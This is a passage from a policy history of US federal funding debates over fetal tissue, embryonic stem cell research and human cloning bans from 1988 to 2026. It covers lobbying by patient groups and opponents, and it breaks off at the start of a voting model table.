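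Congress, meanwhile, seems to have changed very little. In March 1993 the House backed an amendment helping fetal tissue research by 253 to 173, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). That majority was smaller than the one for overriding Bush's veto, although the two votes were on different questions. By 1992 patients and doctors had helped build a majority for repeal that included some opponents of abortion, but Bush could block the bill with his veto until the election removed him from office.

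Lobbying is a more plausible cause of the law that followed Clinton's order than of the order itself. The next president could have reversed the order, but the NIH Revitalization Act, signed in June 1993, put federal support for transplant research into statute, along with safeguards that closely followed the panel's advice.

### The safeguards

NIH's *Report to Congress* (1999) sets out the conditions. Most of them answer a particular objection that the panel had heard.

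| Rule in the 1993 law | Objection it answered |
|---|---|
| A woman must consent to the abortion before anyone asks her to donate | The chance to help a patient might sway a woman who was undecided |
| She may not choose the recipient or learn who it is | Women might conceive or abort in order to treat a relative |
| Nobody may buy or sell the tissue, though reasonable handling costs are allowed | Women might abort for money, and clinics might encourage them to |
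| Doctors may not change the timing or method of an abortion solely to obtain tissue | Clinics might delay abortions or use riskier methods to get better tissue |
| Researchers must know, and must tell recipients, that the tissue may come from an abortion | People who objected to abortion might take part without knowing it |

The rule about recipients addressed a real problem, since a few women had publicly proposed getting pregnant to donate fetal tissue to a sick relative.

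Asking for consent in the right order only partly answers Sullivan's objection. It controls what the clinic tells a woman, but she may already know about donation from the news. A British committee went further in 1989, proposing that the woman be told nothing about what would happen to the tissue. In 1996 Congress's auditors visited the American research centres and found that they were obtaining consent properly, with no reported violations. But signed forms could not show whether a woman would have decided differently had donation been impossible. Burtchaell objected to the partnership itself, so no procedure would have satisfied him.

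### The Parkinson's trials

Once federal money was available, NIH paid for two controlled trials, one led from the University of Colorado and the other from Mount Sinai in New York. Most earlier transplants had no comparison group, and their results were inconsistent. Patients who hope to improve after brain surgery may report that they did, and their symptoms also vary from day to day. Both trials therefore randomly assigned patients to a transplant or sham surgery, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which operation each patient had received.

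The Colorado trial, published in 2001, enrolled 40 people with severe Parkinson's. Surgeons put fetal cells into the brains of half of them. For the others, they drilled holes in the skull but didn't enter the brain. After a year the patients rated how much they had changed, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. On standard tests of movement, transplant patients aged 60 or under improved but older ones didn't. Later, about 15 percent of those with transplants developed uncontrolled movements that persisted even when doctors cut or stopped their drugs.

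The Mount Sinai trial, published in 2003, followed 34 patients for two years. Some received tissue from one fetus per side of the brain, some from four per side, and some had sham surgery. The transplants again made no significant difference overall to movement scores, and 13 of the 23 patients who received them developed involuntary movements that continued when they were off medication. The transplanted cells often survived and made dopamine. The trials don't rule out a benefit for some younger or less severely ill patients, but campaigners had led people to expect far more.

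Diabetes patients fared no better. In the March 1993 debate, Dan Glickman, a Democrat from Kansas, told the House that fetal tissue would probably bring a diabetes cure "sooner rather than later", but it did not. When the same diabetes charity later lobbied for embryonic stem cells, anti-abortion campaigners recalled how hard it had pushed for fetal tissue research. Convergency's *Stem-Cell Research Stirs Passions On Both Sides of Political Debate* describes their frustration.

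The criticism of the promises made for the transplants was fair, but it is a much weaker argument for the moratorium. Nobody knew in 1988 that the transplants would disappoint, and it took federally funded trials to find out. Under the moratorium, surgeons could still operate with private money, but the trials most likely to show whether the operation worked had to wait.

### The limits of 2019 and 2026

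In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped NIH's own scientists from using tissue from elective abortions. NIH's *NOT-OD-19-128* (2019) required outside applicants to justify using the tissue and give its quantity, source and cost, and barred trainees from proposing to use it. Any proposal that scored well enough for funding then went to an ethics advisory board. In 2020 the board recommended against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026).

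The board's legal basis came from the repeal campaign. Congress was angry that Sullivan had ignored the 1988 panel, so the 1993 law stopped a health secretary from refusing funding on ethical grounds unless an ethics board recommended doing so. Lawmakers assumed the board would restrain a hostile secretary, but the secretary appoints its members, and Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research* describes the 2020 board as filled with opponents of abortion.

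The Biden administration dropped the board and the other restrictions in April 2021, but NIH's spending on fetal tissue research did not recover. It fell from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in fiscal year 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026).

On 22 January 2026, another *Roe* anniversary, NIH decided to stop funding research with tissue from elective abortions, a day before it paused new embryonic stem cell lines. The rule exempts tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, as well as fetal cell lines that already existed on 5 June 2019, according to UCI's *Use of Human Fetal Tissue in research*, a guide for University of California researchers. That would include the old lines used to make vaccines. Existing grants continue, but researchers must spend the money on other work within the same project. HHS extended the rule to the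 rest of the department on 23 January, the day of the annual March for Life.

This limit is much broader than the 1988 moratorium, which did not apply to laboratory research. Its exception for miscarriages resembles Bush's tissue bank, and researchers again complain that tissue from miscarriages is often unusable.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that NIH had consulted no scientists and given no notice to projects already under way. Johnson, in *NIH says it will stop funding research using human fetal tissue*, quoted Tomasz Nowakowski, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, who had found cells in fetal brains that seem to matter in how brain tumours form. Those cells don't appear in organoids, the lab-grown tissue that NIH recommends as an alternative. Anti-abortion groups and the National Catholic Bioethics Center welcomed the decision.

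The critics whom Johnson and Scientific American quoted were scientists, other academics and an official of the ISSCR. In 1991 the critics had included people with Parkinson's and parents of diabetic children. One likely reason for the difference is that the patients in 1991 were waiting for a particular operation. The projects that lost support in 2026 covered subjects from HIV to early human development, and the patients who might eventually benefit have less reason to know about the work.

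The rule was still in force in late 2026. In October, the War Department issued a matching order that also covers animal experiments. Ertelt reports that its officials must now screen research protocols, funding notices and awards for fetal tissue.

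## American federal funding for embryonic stem cells

The 1993 law that secured federal money for fetal tissue transplants also removed an obstacle to embryo research by dropping the requirement that an ethics board review any government-funded work on IVF. No such board had existed after 1980, so NIH had funded no IVF research. In September 1994 an NIH panel recommended paying for a range of research on embryos, but two months later the Republicans won both houses of Congress.

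The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, a history critical of embryo research, describes a meeting that December of NIH advisers, who expected the new Congress to restrict funding. One proposed finding out which legislators had relatives with which illnesses, so that scientists could visit those legislators and discuss their family histories. Patient coalitions later did something similar on a much larger scale, but too late to stop the first restriction.

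### The budget clause and the 1999 legal opinion

In January 1996 Congress added a clause to the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), now known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment after Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. The clause bars HHS, which includes NIH, from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, or for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed" or knowingly put at risk. It does not restrict private or state funding. The clause expires with each year's budget, but Congress has renewed it every time. Anyone who wants to remove it has to contest a spending bill that keeps the department running.

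Congress wrote the clause before anyone had grown human embryonic stem cells. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin was the first to do so, in 1998, using surplus embryos and money from Geron, a California biotechnology company. Laboratories that had never handled an embryo could then grow these cells, and it wasn't obvious whether the clause applied to their work.

Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded on 15 January 1999 that the ban on federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed did not cover research using embryonic stem cells. She reasoned that stem cells aren't embryos, because they can't develop into a person. In her view, a scientist who received the cells from elsewhere was not doing research in which an embryo was destroyed, even though someone had destroyed one to obtain them. NIH could therefore pay for research using the cells as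 long as others paid to derive them.

Seventy members of the House, including Dickey, protested to Donna Shalala, the health secretary. They argued that the clause also covered research that "follows or depends upon" the destruction of an embryo, the investigative journalism organisation the Center for Public Integrity reported in 2000. They believed that funding the use of stem cells would increase demand for them and so lead to more embryos being destroyed. Shalala replied that nothing in the legislative history suggested Congress had meant to stop research that didn't involve embryos. That was a fair reading of the clause's wording, though Congress could hardly have discussed the cell lines, which did not yet exist when it passed the clause.

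Rabb's distinction between using stem cells and deriving them worked better as law than as ethics. In September 1999 President Clinton's bioethics commission concluded that, for public policy, there was no ethical difference between the two when the cells came from surplus embryos, and it wanted the government to fund both. Opponents also saw no real difference, but they objected to federal funding for either.

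### Patients' CURe

The Alliance for Aging Research, a Washington nonprofit that promoted research for older Americans, set up the Patients' Coalition for Urgent Research, or Patients' CURe, in May 1999. The coalition's chairman, Daniel Perry, said it existed partly to support the finding that federal funding was legal. Its 34 member groups included the Christopher Reeve Paralysis Foundation, the American Parkinson Disease Association and the Juvenile Diabetes Foundation, which had lobbied for fetal tissue research ten years earlier.

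*Campaign Overcomes Anti-Abortion Challenge to Preserve Federal Funding*, a case study in the trade newsletter PR News, describes how the coalition spent its $160,000 budget. The coalition worked with Hill & Knowlton, a large public relations firm, which ran four focus groups and found that people responded to the possible benefits for patients. The firm then wrote messages about hope, faster cures and public oversight. A 16-year-old with diabetes, a paralysed veteran and a person with Parkinson's presented them to journalists.

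The coalition also tried to separate stem cells from the abortion debate by publicising supporters who opposed abortion, including Senator Strom Thurmond, who had already backed fetal tissue research, and Representative Brian Bilbray of California. Theologians from several religions signed a letter to Congress. They accepted that "all human life must be protected" but distinguished an embryo frozen in liquid nitrogen, which no one would ever place in a womb, from an unborn child already in one.

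That autumn, opponents failed to get the House to consider an amendment against the funding, and the Senate defeated another. PR News gave the campaign an honourable mention in its awards, but its account relies on the people who ran the campaign and probably overstates their influence. Rabb had issued the opinion four months before the coalition existed, and it would stand unless Congress changed the clause. Defending the opinion was easier than passing a new law.

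The Center for Public Integrity reviewed the Alliance for Aging Research's tax returns. Geron had given the alliance $25,000 in 1998, and Geron's former chief executive sat on the alliance's board. Pfizer gave about $200,000 that year, Eli Lilly gave $130,000, and ten other companies gave smaller amounts. Hoechst Marion Roussel, another drug company, had given $465,000 in 1997. The alliance also received $20,000 over two years from a law firm that lobbied for Geron on stem cells.

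Geron stood to gain if taxpayers funded the basic research, because it had helped pay for the discovery and held commercial rights to some uses of the cells. But it gave only about 4 percent of the roughly $640,000 that these companies contributed to the alliance in 1998, and most of the others had no particular stake in embryonic cells. The 34 groups also included established charities with their own members and reasons to want the research. The coalition was more than a front for Geron, but a member of Congress who met the paralysed veteran would have had little reason to think about who paid for the organisation behind the meeting.

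The coalition's use of polling deserves more criticism. It advertised a survey in which 74 percent of Americans favoured federal funding. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the question left out the fact that scientists destroy an embryo to obtain the cells and that some stem cells come from other parts of the body. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the public thought about the dispute.

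Opponents had money too. The National Right to Life Committee spent more than $340,000 on in-house lobbying in 1999, and the Christian Coalition had spent almost $4 million since 1997, though both totals covered other issues as well. The Catholic bishops' conference helped get about 50,000 people to write to Congress. The biotechnology industry's trade association spent $1.7 million on lobbying, also on several issues. These sums all exceed $160,000, which makes it harder to say which side's spending mattered.

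In August 2000 NIH issued guidelines for funding research on cells from frozen surplus embryos. It had not awarded any grants under them when George W. Bush, who had campaigned against the funding, took office in January 2001.

### Faxes and children

After the election, Lawrence Soler, the chief lobbyist of the renamed Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, decided that the cause needed a new organisation. Soler was 32, had type 1 diabetes and wore an insulin pump. He founded the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research with Tim Leshan, who handled public policy for the American Society for Cell Biology. They wanted to combine scientific expertise with patients' experience. A July 2001 Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Convergency, describes how they did this.

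Patients' CURe had been an alliance of patient groups with low-profile funding from companies. The new coalition openly included the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's trade association, alongside the Parkinson's Action Network, the ALS Association and the Association of American Medical Colleges. It hired Vicki Hart, a Republican lobbyist who had long worked for the former Senate leader Bob Dole. Its supporters wrote newspaper articles and sent about 70,000 faxes to Congress.

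On 7 June Soler told the coalition's weekly conference call that Bush was about to refuse the funding. Members alerted their supporters, who called the White House so often that an official asked the coalition to stop them. No announcement came. Later that month 200 children with diabetes visited Congress, officially to ask for more diabetes research. One of them, three-year-old Cody Anderson from Utah, met his senator, Orrin Hatch, who then mentioned the visit on national television while arguing for embryonic stem cell research.

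Hatch, a conservative opponent of abortion, had already declared his support for the funding, but the boy's visit gave him a way to explain that support to people who might have found it surprising. In response, Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey and 13 colleagues who opposed the funding asked Bush to meet Hannah, Luke and Mark, three children who had once been frozen embryos and whom infertile couples had adopted.

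The two sides also fought over vocabulary. The coalition called the embryos "fertilized eggs", arguing that they had not implanted in a womb. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee called this plainly inaccurate, and he was right biologically, since a five-day-old blastocyst is well past the single-cell stage.

By early July, officials were considering a compromise that would fund research only on cells that scientists had already extracted. The coalition had plausibly helped move Bush away from a complete refusal. But Soler's warning was second-hand, and Bush faced other pressure to compromise. Polls showed strong public support for the research, and dozens of Republican legislators, including some prominent opponents of abortion, had endorsed it.

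### Bush's date

Bush announced the policy on television on 9 August 2001. It allowed federal funding only for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed on that date and came from surplus embryos whose donors had consented without payment.

The cut-off date addressed the objection from the 70 House members. Under Rabb's opinion alone, a clinic or company might have destroyed more embryos knowing that federally funded scientists would want the cells. Because the date had already passed, new lines could not qualify for federal money, which removed that incentive. NIH's 2026 rule on fetal tissue also uses a past cut-off date for older cell lines.

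Bush's policy allowed the first federal grants for the research that patients wanted, while assuring opponents that the grants wouldn't reward further destruction of embryos. Some opponents still thought the government was profiting from a wrong, and scientists complained that the eligible lines would age and could not represent the full range of patients. Bush had spoken of more than 60 lines, but only about 20 ever became available, since many of the others failed to grow or never left the laboratories that owned them. Researchers have tried to measure how much this held back the science.

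Critics often called the policy a ban on stem cell research. Senator John Kerry did so four times in one short radio address during the 2004 presidential campaign. The New Atlantis correctly objects that private and state-funded scientists could still derive and use new lines, and that NIH spent $294 million on embryonic stem cell research under Bush. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought the word was fair because the policy did forbid federal spending on newer lines. But that is a funding restriction, and calling it a ban would have led many voters to think the research was illegal.

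### Two vetoes

The coalition spent the next few years trying to remove the cutoff date, while also campaigning to keep research cloning legal. Mike Castle, a Republican from Delaware, and Diana DeGette, a Democrat from Colorado, sponsored a bill to fund research on stem cell lines from surplus embryos, no matter when scientists had made the lines. The bill left the budget clause in place, so NIH still could not have paid for destroying an embryo. In May 2005 the House passed it 238 to 194, with 50 Republicans in favour. That July Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate and a transplant surgeon who opposed abortion, announced his support for the bill.

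The Senate passed the bill in July 2006 by 63 to 37. Bush vetoed it the next day, surrounded by families who had adopted frozen embryos. It was his first veto in more than five years as president. The House vote to override him, 235 to 193, fell 51 votes short of the required two-thirds.

Both houses passed a similar bill in 2007, after the Democrats took over Congress. During the Senate debate that April, one senator after another described the illnesses of relatives, constituents or themselves. One senator wondered whether a parent with Alzheimer's would still be suffering if the research had started years earlier. There was little reason to think an earlier start would have helped, because Alzheimer's damages many kinds of cell across the brain and was one of the least promising candidates for a cell transplant. The New Atlantis complains that these speeches ignored the moral status of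 the embryo, which was what the two sides disagreed about, since nobody in the debate opposed relieving suffering.

Bush vetoed this bill too, in June 2007, and neither house voted to override. As with fetal tissue in 1992, patient groups had helped build a majority that included opponents of abortion, but it was too small to overcome a president's veto.

### Reprogrammed cells and the 2009 order

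In November 2007, Thomson's laboratory and Shinya Yamanaka's in Kyoto separately reported that they had turned ordinary human cells into induced pluripotent stem cells. Bush had already told NIH to pursue ways of making pluripotent cells without destroying embryos, and his supporters felt vindicated. Many scientists replied that the discovery had depended on studying embryonic cells, and that nobody yet knew whether the new cells were equivalent to embryonic ones.

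The discovery came too late to save Bush's policy. On 9 March 2009 President Obama revoked it by executive order and told NIH to write new rules. The coalition had lobbied hard for the order, and Obama's election made it certain. But the coalition's earlier work may have mattered more here than it had for fetal tissue in 1993. John McCain, Obama's Republican opponent, had voted for both bills that Bush vetoed, so either candidate would probably have dropped Bush's cutoff date for eligible stem cell lines.

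NIH's new guidelines, which took effect in July 2009, removed the cutoff date but kept most of the other limits. Stem cell lines had to come from surplus embryos, and the donors had to give informed consent and receive no payment. NIH would not fund work on lines from cloned embryos or from embryos made for research. It set up a public registry and reviewed each line before adding it.

### The Sherley lawsuit

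James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, sued to stop the new policy. They persuaded an appeals court that they had a right to sue because they would face more competition for NIH grants. Like the 70 House members in 1999, they mainly argued that research on embryonic stem cells depends on destroying embryos and so falls under the budget clause.

In August 2010 Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, agreed and halted the funding. He reasoned that deriving the cells and using them were parts of the same research, which would have made Bush's grants illegal too. An appeals court let the funding resume after about two weeks, and in April 2011 it overturned Lamberth's order by two votes to one. The majority found the clause ambiguous. It noted that "are destroyed" is in the present tense, which suggests the current project rather than earlier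 work in another laboratory. Congress had also renewed the clause every year, knowing how the department interpreted it.

The coalition filed a brief in the case, with free help from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The coalition's former president, writing for the Prevent Cancer Foundation (2012), said that the brief had influenced the decision. This is hard to establish, because the court based its decision on the wording of the clause and on the deference that judges then gave to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2024 it abandoned that kind of deference, so a challenge to a future policy might fare differently, though it left older rulings in place.

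The coalition closed a few months after the Supreme Court's refusal. Amy Comstock Rick, its last president, told its more than 100 member organisations that federal funding was no longer the main issue, according to a news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. Another group, focused on getting the cells into clinical use, took over its work. A week earlier, scientists had announced the first stem cells from cloned human embryos, and even that had drawn little reaction.

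The closure made sense at the time, but the coalition had won less permanent protection than the fetal tissue campaigners, who got federal support written into law in 1993. Legislation to write Obama's order into law never passed, so the funding still depended on an order that any president could revoke and on guidelines that NIH could rewrite. The first Trump administration left both alone, even while it restricted fetal tissue research.

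### "Patients first"

In April 2025, 29 members of Congress asked President Trump to end federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Capitol Releases' *Embryo-destroying research funds are better spent on existing, effective, and ethical treatments* (2025) names Chris Smith and Roger Wicker, by then a senator, among their leaders. The ISSCR replied that the funding had begun under Bush and continued under the next three presidents, with support from both parties.

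Nine months later, on 23 January 2026, NIH paused its review of new lines under the heading of putting patients first. As under Bush's policy, a line's eligibility now depends on a date, but the list is far longer and includes many lines that carry disease mutations.

| Policy | Embryonic stem cell lines open to federal research money |
|---|---|
| Clinton, August 2000 | Lines from frozen surplus embryos, with no cut-off date (no grants awarded) |
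| Bush, August 2001 | Lines that existed on 9 August 2001, of which about 20 became available |
| Obama, July 2009 | Lines from surplus embryos, whatever their date, once NIH has registered them |
| Trump, January 2026 | The 503 lines on the registry when the pause began |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, presented the change as a move from "practices becoming obsolete" to more promising alternatives. NIH made no argument about the moral status of embryos in its press release. In the formal notice, NIH, which had last approved a new line in December 2023, justified the pause by the fall in applications. It added that its support for embryonic stem cells had levelled off since 2019, while support for reprogrammed cells kept rising.

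A fall in applications is a weak reason to stop reviewing the few that still arrive. Registering a line also does not commit NIH to any spending, because a scientist who wants to work on it must still win a grant. It is hard to see how pausing reviews alone would get treatments to patients sooner. Cutting the grants would at least free money for other research, and supporters of tighter limits asked for this when NIH invited comments.

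In a letter published by Grassley (2026), six senators and 17 representatives, all Republicans, urged NIH to close the registry and end all funding for embryonic stem cell research. They called the research unethical first and unproductive second. They wrote that NIH had spent more than $1.2 billion on it between 2021 and 2024, but that the "biological miracles" the actor Christopher Reeve once predicted had never appeared. By contrast, they credited adult stem cells, umbilical cord blood and reprogrammed cells with treatments for millions of patients.

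This comparison groups very different treatments together. Most of those millions had transplants of blood-forming cells, which doctors have used for decades and which can't replace lost neurons. In *Public Comment*, written for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, Louttit (2026) says that adult stem cells are the only kind used in any therapy with American approval. If so, no therapy using reprogrammed cells had been approved either, and the lack of approvals for embryonic cells is no reason to prefer reprogrammed ones.

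One of Louttit's better arguments was that supporters of the research had promised to prefer an alternative. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who did not regard these embryos as human lives, wrote in 2001 that he would gladly get equally flexible cells another way, even at considerable extra time and expense, to avoid offending people who disagreed. Louttit also warned that some patients would refuse treatments made from embryonic cells, as some Americans refused vaccines because of their links to old fetal cell lines. That is a real drawback, but those patients would gain nothing from keeping the treatments from others.

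In a joint submission, the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026), Catholic doctors' and nurses' associations, and the National Catholic Partnership on Disability objected to the use of people with disabilities such as Parkinson's to justify the research. They argued that any treatment that fails to respect human dignity erodes everyone's dignity, including that of disabled people. They also claimed that, "until recently", embryonic stem cells had cured nobody. Their footnotes cite a news report about a man who was treated with cells from an embryonic line and may have been the first person cured of type 1 diabetes.

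Scientists and universities made up most of the other side. The ISSCR called embryonic cells an irreplaceable benchmark for testing the alternatives, and pointed to late-stage trials in Parkinson's, type 1 diabetes and epilepsy. It warned that restrictions could derail clinical programmes. That would be a serious objection to closing the registry, but a weaker one to the pause, which leaves the existing lines available. The University of California's *UC Response to NIH Pause on New Submissions* asked NIH to keep accepting new lines and to phase in any future shift. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Share your feedback with the NIH*, a set of suggested answers from Thomson's old university, says that new lines would add genetic diversity and help researchers study disease.

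FASEB's *Response to Request for Information* (2026), from a federation of 20 biological societies, is more cautious. FASEB asked NIH to lift the pause but accepted that the existing lines are good enough for checking new reprogrammed cells, and suggested that NIH set criteria for when a new line is necessary. It also said that federal limits on embryonic cells had helped cause the shift to reprogrammed ones. If so, the shift is only partly evidence of which cells are better. But Bush's cutoff date ceased to apply in 2009, and most of the growth in the use of reprogrammed cells came later, so convenience and scientific merit must explain a good deal of it.

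From 1999, the patient coalitions defended the research mainly on the grounds that it would lead to cures, so their case depended on a prediction. When the cures took longer than they had implied and another source of flexible cells appeared, opponents could agree that patients should come first and still ask for the money to go elsewhere. An argument that surplus embryos have little moral status would not have weakened in this way, but it would probably have attracted fewer allies such as Thurmond and Hatch.

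Most of the people asking for an end to the funding don't base their own opposition on research results. The Catholic groups wrote that their ethical opposition had remained constant for nearly three decades, and an approved cure for diabetes would be unlikely to change it. They use the argument about patients to reach people who don't share their view of embryos, much as Patients' CURe used theologians to reach people who held that view. NIH, however, has presented the matter as a scientific assessment, so its reasoning would favour resuming registration if the late-stage trials succeed.

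Patient charities have been much less visible in this dispute than they were in 2001. Some may have responded anonymously, which NIH allowed. They also had a more urgent problem. The Michael J. Fox Foundation's *Leading Parkinson's Organizations Urge Congress to Strengthen Research Funding* (2026) records that in April the three leading Parkinson's organisations were fighting a proposed $5 billion cut to NIH's budget, which would threaten all kinds of Parkinson's research.

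NIH stopped taking comments on 24 April. In June its registry page still carried the notice of the pause, and the agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

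## Why Congress passed no ban on human cloning

While the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research was campaigning for stem cell funding in 2001, it had to stop Congress from outlawing research cloning. Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning. The coalition, the biotechnology industry and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, all opposed it. Yet Congress failed to ban it in 1998, 2002 and 2003.

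The 1998 attempt began after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and a Chicago scientist named Richard Seed said he would clone a person. Republican senators proposed a ban on making cloned human embryos for any purpose, while Democrats proposed to ban only their use to produce a child. The Republicans needed 60 votes to end debate on their bill and got 42, all from opponents of abortion. The Center for Genetics and Society, which was itself lobbying for limits on cloning, complained in *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* that the biotechnology industry endorsed the Democratic bill but did nothing to pass it after the Republican bill failed.

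### The two bills

In 2001, after two teams of scientists announced plans to clone people, Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to make it a crime to create a cloned human embryo. A rival bill by James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, would have banned only cloning meant to produce a child, and only for ten years. On 31 July the House passed Weldon's bill 265 to 162, with the support of 200 of the 221 Republicans and 63 of the 210 Democrats.

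In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored a similar total ban with Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, sponsored a ban on reproductive cloning alone. By late March 2002 each bill seemed a few votes short of a majority, and the Senate put off voting.

Two announcements kept the issue in the news. In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, said it had made the first cloned human embryos. The most developed had only six cells, far too few to yield stem cells. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials engineered life on Earth, said that a cloned baby had been born, but never produced proof. In February 2003 the House rejected a version of Greenwood's bill by 231 to 174. It then passed Weldon's again, by 241 to 155, but the Senate still didn't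 vote.

Johnson (2003) compared the new bills in *Human Cloning*, written for the Congressional Research Service. Weldon's bill and a Senate bill sponsored by Orrin Hatch and Feinstein both carried up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of at least $1 million. Weldon's also prohibited importing any product derived from a cloned embryo, so Americans could not legally have brought home a treatment made from one. The Hatch bill allowed research on cloned embryos for up to 14 days if it had ethics review and the egg donors' consent.

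Supporters of the total ban argued that nobody could enforce a partial one. If laboratories were legally making cloned embryos, someone could take one to a clinic and start a pregnancy. To prevent this, Hatch's bill would have forbidden cloning in any laboratory that also handled eggs for fertility treatment. That would have made misuse harder, but a ban on all cloned embryos would have been simpler.

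The two sides also disagreed about what to call the embryos. The Hatch bill called them "unfertilized blastocysts", which was accurate because no sperm was involved. But at a March 2003 hearing Feinstein described the 14-day limit as the point at which an egg cell "begins to divide", though a cloned embryo starts dividing within about a day. Brownback replied that something five days old, with several hundred cells, was no longer an egg. The exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Promoting Ethical Regenerative Medicine Research and Prohibiting Immoral Human Reproductive Cloning* (2003).

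### Who lobbied

Three groups of organisations lobbied against research cloning, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). The National Right to Life Committee and the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, believed that embryos deserve the same protection as people and helped form Americans to Ban Cloning. William Kristol, a conservative magazine editor, led Stop Human Cloning, which warned about "designer babies" and promoted treatments using adult stem cells. An affiliate of the group spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements in North Dakota and Georgia.

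The third group was on the left and supported abortion rights. It included the Center for Genetics and Society and the International Center for Technology Assessment, which feared that rich parents would eventually buy genetic advantages for their children. Friends of the Earth saw cloning as a danger to nature. Some feminists objected that companies would exploit women for their eggs. One leader of a women's group told political scientists that the technology was "really about marketing something to a very large, well population", according to *Case Overview, Human Cloning*. These groups wanted a moratorium on research cloning rather than a permanent ban.

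The National Right to Life Committee began playing down its role so that its new allies could approach liberal senators. Richard Doerflinger of the Catholic bishops' conference welcomed arguments that didn't depend on opposing abortion. But the alliance won over few liberals in the House. Richard Hayes, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, claimed that almost 20 Democrats who favoured abortion rights voted for Weldon's bill. According to the centre's later history, 12 liberal Democrats did. Even if 20 Democrats had switched sides, the bill would have passed the House easily.

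The patient coalition had about 70 member organisations by April 2002. Its board included representatives of Columbia University, which had earned at least $270 million from its discoveries since 1982, and the University of Wisconsin, whose stem cell patent would become more valuable if research cloning stayed legal. The Christopher Reeve Paralysis Foundation hired Dale Bumpers, a former Democratic senator. Connie Mack, a former Republican senator who had voted against abortion and survived cancer, also lobbied for research cloning while sitting on the boards of two biotechnology companies.

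National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001) reported that the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a coalition member, spent $1.63 million on lobbying in the first half of 2001. The National Right to Life Committee spent $418,000. Both figures include lobbying on other issues, and the committee's figure excludes spending on grassroots campaigns. Carl Feldbaum, BIO's president, thought the disease groups were "by far the most powerful witnesses".

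### Patients against patients

At the White House on 10 April 2002, President Bush called for a total ban on human cloning and then posed for photographs with patients in wheelchairs. Twenty days later, four senators, also joined by patients in wheelchairs, held a press conference to support research cloning. National Journal's *Patient-Lobbyists Divided Over Cloning* (2002) described how some of these patients had become involved.

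Christopher Reeve, a film actor paralysed in a riding accident, was the best-known advocate of research cloning. He told a Senate hearing that without treatments made from his own DNA he was "out of luck", because his body might reject anyone else's cells. He also argued that government should do the greatest good for the greatest number, and said that 100 million Americans had serious or chronic incurable diseases. Michael Manganiello, a senior vice president of Reeve's foundation, was also president of the patient coalition.

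Kris Gulden, a former police officer from Virginia, appeared in the coalition's advertisements. A driver had hit her in 1998 while she was training for a bicycle ride to raise money for AIDS programmes. She knew nothing about the coalition until she met a lobbyist from Reeve's foundation. Gulden (2002) told senators that she didn't expect a cure within a year and didn't want to exaggerate the research's promise, but asked, "how can you overstate hope?" When a reporter asked about designer babies, she declined to comment, saying she knew only what she had read or seen on CNN.

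James Kelly, a former railway electrician paralysed in a car accident in 1997, had taught himself to read medical studies on the internet. He called Doerflinger to volunteer as a spokesman against cloning. Kelly said he didn't care about religion or abortion and only wanted cures to reach patients. He thought cloning would take money and scientists away from adult stem cells, which he expected to help people sooner.

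Kelly (2003) gave the Senate some good reasons to doubt that research cloning would soon help patients. In one experiment, mice had rejected stem cells made from their own clones. Even a scientist who favoured the research had warned that its benefits might take a very long time. Kelly was right to be sceptical about the timing, since scientists didn't obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. His evidence for using adult tissue instead was much weaker. He told senators that doctors in Portugal had already reversed paralysis with it, citing an Alabama newspaper.

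Joni Eareckson Tada, who led the Christian disability organisation Joni and Friends, was among those who met Bush on 10 April. She had used a wheelchair since a diving accident 35 years earlier. Tada said that human dignity and respect for life mattered more to her than a cure, and that disabled people would be the first under threat if eugenics and the biotechnology industry set society's morals. She answered Reeve's appeal to the greatest good by saying that on that principle "he'd be euthanized", because his care cost so much.

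Kelly and Tada wanted the same law for very different reasons. Good results from cloning research would have undermined Kelly's argument but not Tada's. Tada's reasoning was closer to that of a disability rights organisation, though her group, unlike most such organisations, was explicitly religious.

Disability and opposition to abortion didn't predict which side someone would take. Jim Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island and the first quadriplegic elected to the House, opposed abortion but supported research cloning. He told the March 2003 hearing that Reeve and Hatch, among others, had advised him. Some supporters of the research also admitted how little they knew. In *What Patients, Advocates and Families Say*, from the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, the mother of a girl with Rett syndrome, a severe genetic disorder, wrote that it was unclear whether cloning would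 help children like hers.

A foundation recruited Gulden into politics, while Kelly offered his services to the bishops' conference. Both then spoke for campaigns that had already chosen their positions.

### A small voting model

Suppose that Congress had three possible outcomes: a ban on both kinds of cloning, a ban on reproductive cloning only, or no law. Suppose also that everyone belonged to one of two sides, with these preferences:

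| Side | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
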